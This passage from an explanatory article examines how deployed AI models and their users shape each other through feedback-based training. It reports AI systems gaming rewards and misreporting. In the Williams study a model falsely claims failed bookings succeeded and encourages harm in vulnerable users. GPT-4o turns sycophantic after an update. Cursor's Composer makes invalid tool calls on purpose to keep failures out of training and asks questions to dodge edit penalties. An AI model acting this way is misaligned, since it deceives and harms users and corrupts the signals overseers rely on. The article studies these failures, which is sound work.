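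and settles at 0.32/n. A 95% confidence interval that counts only the latest noise therefore covers the stable point about 91% of the time. If the feedback slope were 0.9 instead of 0.5, coverage would fall to about 61%.

Gao and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, on an educational setting built partly from real data, and on a router that determines which language model responses are sampled to train it. In all three, conventional confidence regions could be far too small. The router experiment is a useful test of a self-training system, but it doesn't measure how users respond to a deployed model.

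### How people adapt their prompts

A randomized experiment provides the best evidence that a model changes people's prompts. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts. Participants didn't know which model they had, but those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than those with DALL-E 2, and the difference grew over successive attempts.

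The researchers then ran each group's prompts through both models and measured how similar the resulting images were to the target. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 raised average similarity by 0.0084. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079 on the same model, though this gain is less certain (p = 0.024). They gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2. A developer who tested the new model only on prompts logged from the old one would have missed about half of the improvement. Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage and was no substitute for people's own adaptation.

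Jahani and colleagues explain the longer prompts with a model in which users choose how much effort x to spend. The quality of the result is 1 − exp(−θsx), where θ is the generator's capability and s is the user's skill, and each unit of effort reduces the user's payoff by k. They state that the best x rises with θ, but this is true only when θs is below about 2.7k. With k = 0.1 and s = 1, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the best x from 3.2 to 2.6. The measured adaptation doesn't depend on this model, but the model explains it only when k is large enough relative to θs.

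Each participant in the experiment had an assigned image to reproduce, so a better generator could change how they worded their prompts but not what they tried to make. Nobody retrained a generator on the new prompts. The evidence that models change which topics people choose is weaker. OpenAI observed in 2025 that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, but it did not measure whether changes in the model caused this.

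### Simulated users whose feedback the model can game

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the model's other effect, on feedback, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, using a method that learns from individual responses marked good or bad. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

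In the booking task, the user couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to target them while behaving appropriately with the others.

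The closed-form optimum helps explain why the model targeted vulnerable users. The prompts contained background details that hinted at a user's vulnerability, so vulnerable users' prompts had a different optimum, which didn't depend on how rare those users were. Each therapy conversation had only one response, to an opening prompt from a fixed set, so this part of the experiment is an ordinary contextual bandit with a bad reward. Manipulation can therefore appear without any change in the prompt distribution.

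In the advice task, by contrast, the model's first answer influenced what the user did, which affected later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. Their results show what training can do when some users reward harmful responses, but not how many real users do so.

Adding safety training or using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

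### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

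When a reward is a weighted sum of signals, a small change in the weights can switch which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 above the honest one. The flattering answer gets the higher combined reward once user ratings have more than 37.5% of the weight.

The tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The user test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention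 to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This case is good evidence that a reward from real users can contribute to worse behaviour in a deployed model. It is weaker evidence of how much the reward contributed, because the update also changed memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also did not report that the sycophantic model had changed users' prompts or ratings in ways that affected a later round of training.

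### Training on live traffic

Some developers already retrain often enough for such a loop to operate within a day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on which code suggestions users accept or reject, and the model handles over 400 million requests per day. In September 2025, Cursor reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes on comparable traffic, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit came from showing fewer suggestions that users rejected. The model also changes its own training data, because users can't accept or reject a suggestion it never shows.

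*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for Cursor's coding agent. The company deploys a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and deploys it again, all in about five hours. The short cycle keeps most of the training data close to what the current model produces. In tests against earlier versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is direct evidence that a change to a deployed model altered users' next prompts, although the developer reported it without error bars.

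Composer also learned to influence which of its actions were used in training. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose it fails a task 80% of the time, succeeds 10% of the time and makes an invalid call the other 10%. If penalties halve the failure rate and invalid calls aren't penalized, the rates of success and invalid calls can each rise to 30%. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

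In another case, Cursor's Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. A clarifying question also prompts the user to send another message, so the flawed reward could change later prompts as well as edits.

Composer comes closest to the full loop in the theory because it is repeatedly deployed to real users and trained on their reactions. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how the mix of requests changed between versions, so it remains unknown how strongly each version affects the prompts used in later training. A developer could estimate this effect by randomly assigning users to different versions for several weeks and comparing their requests and their ratings of the answers.
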